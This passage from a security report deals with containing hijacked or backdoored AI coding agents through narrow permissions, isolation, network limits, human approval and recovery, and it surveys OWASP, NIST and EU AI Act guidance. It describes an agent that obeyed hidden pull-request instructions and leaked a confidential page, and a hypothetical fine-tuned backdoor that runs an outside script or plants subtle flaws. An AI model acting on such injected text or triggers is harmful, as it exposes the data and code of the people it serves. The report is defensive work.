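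Excess permissions let an agent leak a confidential page in a demonstration by the company Manifold Security, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026). A contributor to one project hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. When a reviewer asked an agent to examine the change, the agent started a job in a different project, read a confidential page there, and posted its contents where the contributor could see them. The agent was authorized to make all of these calls because it held all of the reviewer's permissions. This was a prompt injection into a clean model, but a backdoored model with the same access could do the same. A token valid only for the project under review would have prevented the agent from reading the confidential page.

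Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Someone has to decide what each task requires, and an agent without a permission it needs will stop halfway. Developers in a hurry may then grant it every permission, which brings back the original risk.

Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of one project and none of the developer's saved passwords. The agent can damage only what is inside. The developer has to set up that environment, and the agent can't use tools and files elsewhere on the computer. Isolation also doesn't protect the project itself, because the agent has to be able to change it.

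Outbound limits let the environment connect only to approved addresses. They can stop a payload from downloading its script or sending out stolen data, no matter how the model writes the command. They also disrupt ordinary work, because programmers constantly install packages from the internet. Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that companies should install packages from an internal collection of approved versions and delete each build environment after its job finishes. He said that if companies also limit outbound connections and use credentials that expire within an hour, a compromised package has very little to steal and no way to send it out.

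The last part of that claim holds only if the approved addresses are safe. Many companies have to allow popular code-sharing sites, and an attacker can store a script on one or send stolen data to an account there.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Thoughtworks cites research by the security company Wiz on a group that attacked developer tools and used stolen credentials for further break-ins within hours. A token that expired after an hour might have been useless by then. The benefit is smaller against a backdoored agent, which can use the token immediately and may be able to request another. Long jobs also have to renew their access, and a failed renewal can waste hours of work.

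### Human approval

A harness that requires human approval pauses before certain actions until a person agrees. Manifold's demonstration worked because the reviewer had allowed the agent to run every tool without asking. A prompt before each action would have given the reviewer a chance to notice that the agent was starting a job in an unrelated project during a code review.

Microsoft's examples of high-impact actions include running commands, which is most of what a coding agent does. Suppose an agent runs 300 commands a day and a developer needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all takes 50 minutes a day, and almost every command will be harmless. After a few days the developer will probably approve requests without reading them, or turn off the approval prompts. An agent working overnight would also stop at the first request until someone approved it in the morning.

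Asking the developer rarely is more practical. Tests and edits inside an isolated copy of the project can run freely, while the harness asks before the agent downloads a program, changes permissions or sends work outside the copy. If that leaves six requests a day, reviewing each for a minute would take only six minutes. The rules for when to ask will miss some dangerous commands, because the same action can take many forms. A limit on network connections can still block some of these, because it doesn't depend on recognising the command.

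The person also has to see the exact action the harness will carry out, because an agent's summary of it is unreliable, as NVIDIA's test with Codex showed. Showing the full command and its destination helps, though a busy developer may not recognise a malicious address.

### A coding agent tries to run outside code

In a hypothetical case, a company downloads a coding model that a stranger has adapted from a well-known base model. The stranger trained it to download and run a script whenever a server returns a certain common error. This resembles the Lazarus demonstration that TechRadar reported, except that the backdoor comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

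The model passes every check before deployment. Its signature is valid because the stranger signed the backdoored file. The file uses the safetensors format, so loading it runs no code, and the model's template matches the original. A comparison with the base model shows small changes throughout the weights, as expected after fine-tuning. The company pins this version, so it keeps running the same backdoored weights.

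The company runs the agent in a disposable container that holds one project. The agent's access token expires after an hour and lets it save changes to only one branch, a separate line of work that a person reviews before merging. The container can connect only to the company's code server and its collection of approved packages. A developer asks the agent to repair a web server, and the work goes normally until the server returns the error. The model then outputs the command.

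The harness detects a request to download and run a program, and prompts the developer for approval. The developer sees an unfamiliar address and refuses, so the program doesn't run. The request is also useful evidence, which lets the developer save the session, report it and take the model out of use even though no scan found the backdoor.

The table shows what happens if the controls fail one after another. Each row assumes that those above it have already failed.

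| Next control to fail | What the attacker can now do | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: the developer agrees without reading | The agent tries to fetch the script | The network refuses the connection, and its log records the attempt |
| Outbound limits: the script is on a site that the company allows | Run any program in the container, and copy out the source code and the token | The token works for one branch and one hour, and a person reviews the branch before merging it |
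| Credentials: the token is long-lasting and covers every project | Read and alter other projects after the container is gone | The developer's own files and passwords are outside the container |
| Isolation: the agent runs directly on the developer's laptop | Steal saved passwords and install software that survives a restart | Only detection and recovery |

Approval, outbound limits and isolation are most valuable when different mistakes defeat them. If each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together once in a thousand attempts. But a script on a trusted code-sharing site may get past both the developer's approval and the outbound limits. If those two always failed together, and isolation still failed independently, all three would fail together once in a hundred attempts.

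A different payload could avoid most of these controls. A backdoor that made the agent write a subtle security flaw into the web server would need no download, outside address or unusual permission. The agent would save the flawed code to its own branch as usual. Code review and testing would then be the only defences, and reviewers miss subtle flaws in human work too. Containment therefore works better against an agent that steals data or runs malicious code than against one that sabotages its assigned work.

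### Recovery

The first step after a suspected attack is to isolate the affected machine. The malicious agent-framework code ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security reported that StepSecurity therefore advised isolating machines before running Python again, even to remove the package. Victims should then rebuild from a clean base and pin the last good version. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, Microsoft likewise told affected developers that returning to the clean version was not enough and they had to rebuild their whole environments.

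The company should next replace its exposed credentials, and do so quickly. The security firm OX recommended treating every secret that the machine could reach as stolen, which may include many that the attacker never touched. The company should replace them from a clean machine, because malicious code still running on the old one could steal the new ones. Techzine's *Microsoft gives guidance on Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain attack* reports that, after attackers stole roughly 400,000 secrets in that attack on JavaScript packages in late 2025, Microsoft told organisations to reset and revoke exposed credentials quickly and to isolate affected build machines.

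Changing passwords doesn't cancel identity tokens already issued, so StepSecurity also advised teams to review which outside identities their cloud accounts trust and what roles those identities hold. Administrators should look for new accounts and keys too, since an attacker with enough access could have created them to get back in later.

Rebuilding from a known clean state is harder when the backdoor may be in the model's weights. If an intruder edited a company's checkpoint, copies made before the edit are clean, and comparing hashes will show which ones they are. If the model already had the backdoor when the company downloaded it, every backup has it too. The company then needs a different model and has to replace any version it fine-tuned from the old one.

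Replacing a backdoored model's weights doesn't remove text that the compromised agent may have written to its memory, a skill file or the project's instructions, and a clean model could follow that text. The company should compare templates, prompts and instruction files with approved copies, and examine or delete memory entries from the period of the compromise. Deleting all of those entries is safer but loses useful notes, so it helps to keep dated versions of the memory store. The company should also re-review any code the agent contributed during that period.

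The company should keep an isolated copy of the old model, its surrounding files and the session logs. Without them, investigators can't repeat the session with a clean model and may never find out whether the weights caused the incident. A week without incidents after the rebuild is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the trigger may not have appeared again.

### Official guidance and legal duties

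The main guidance documents recommend most of these measures but emphasise different ones. NIST's taxonomy covers the science of the attacks and gives relatively little advice on running a system. It notes that scanning model files for conventional vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but that backdoors in the weights need new methods, which have so far only been proposed. Its advice to treat models as untrusted is the basis for containment, though it leaves developers to choose permissions and approvals.

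In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the software security non-profit OWASP recommends tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers, recording dataset versions, isolating models from unverified data and testing with simulated attacks. It also suggests keeping information from users in a vector database, so that operators can change it without retraining the model. This makes bad entries easier to delete, but *AgentPoison* showed that attackers can plant backdoors in such databases, so the databases need their own access controls.

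OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it should have, rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, each one place lower than in 2025. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, said in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on the ranking. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators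 enforce limits while an agent runs.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems, including data poisoning and supply-chain compromise. Security teams use it to plan tests and describe incidents in shared terms, and the new OWASP list refers readers to matching ATLAS entries. National cyber agencies have concentrated on data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends tracking the origin of data, checking hashes and signing trusted versions. These steps make tampering easier to notice, but operators also need runtime limits to contain a model that is already backdoored.

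None of these documents is binding in itself, but the European Union's AI Act does create legal duties. Article 15 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their security has to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside this category, however much access it had. The company that made the underlying model might still have a duty under Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection, though it doesn't mention poisoning specifically.

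Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 15, which is one of the rules for high-risk AI, does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 15 doesn't prescribe particular controls such as signatures or isolation, so companies and regulators will have to work out which measures are sufficient.
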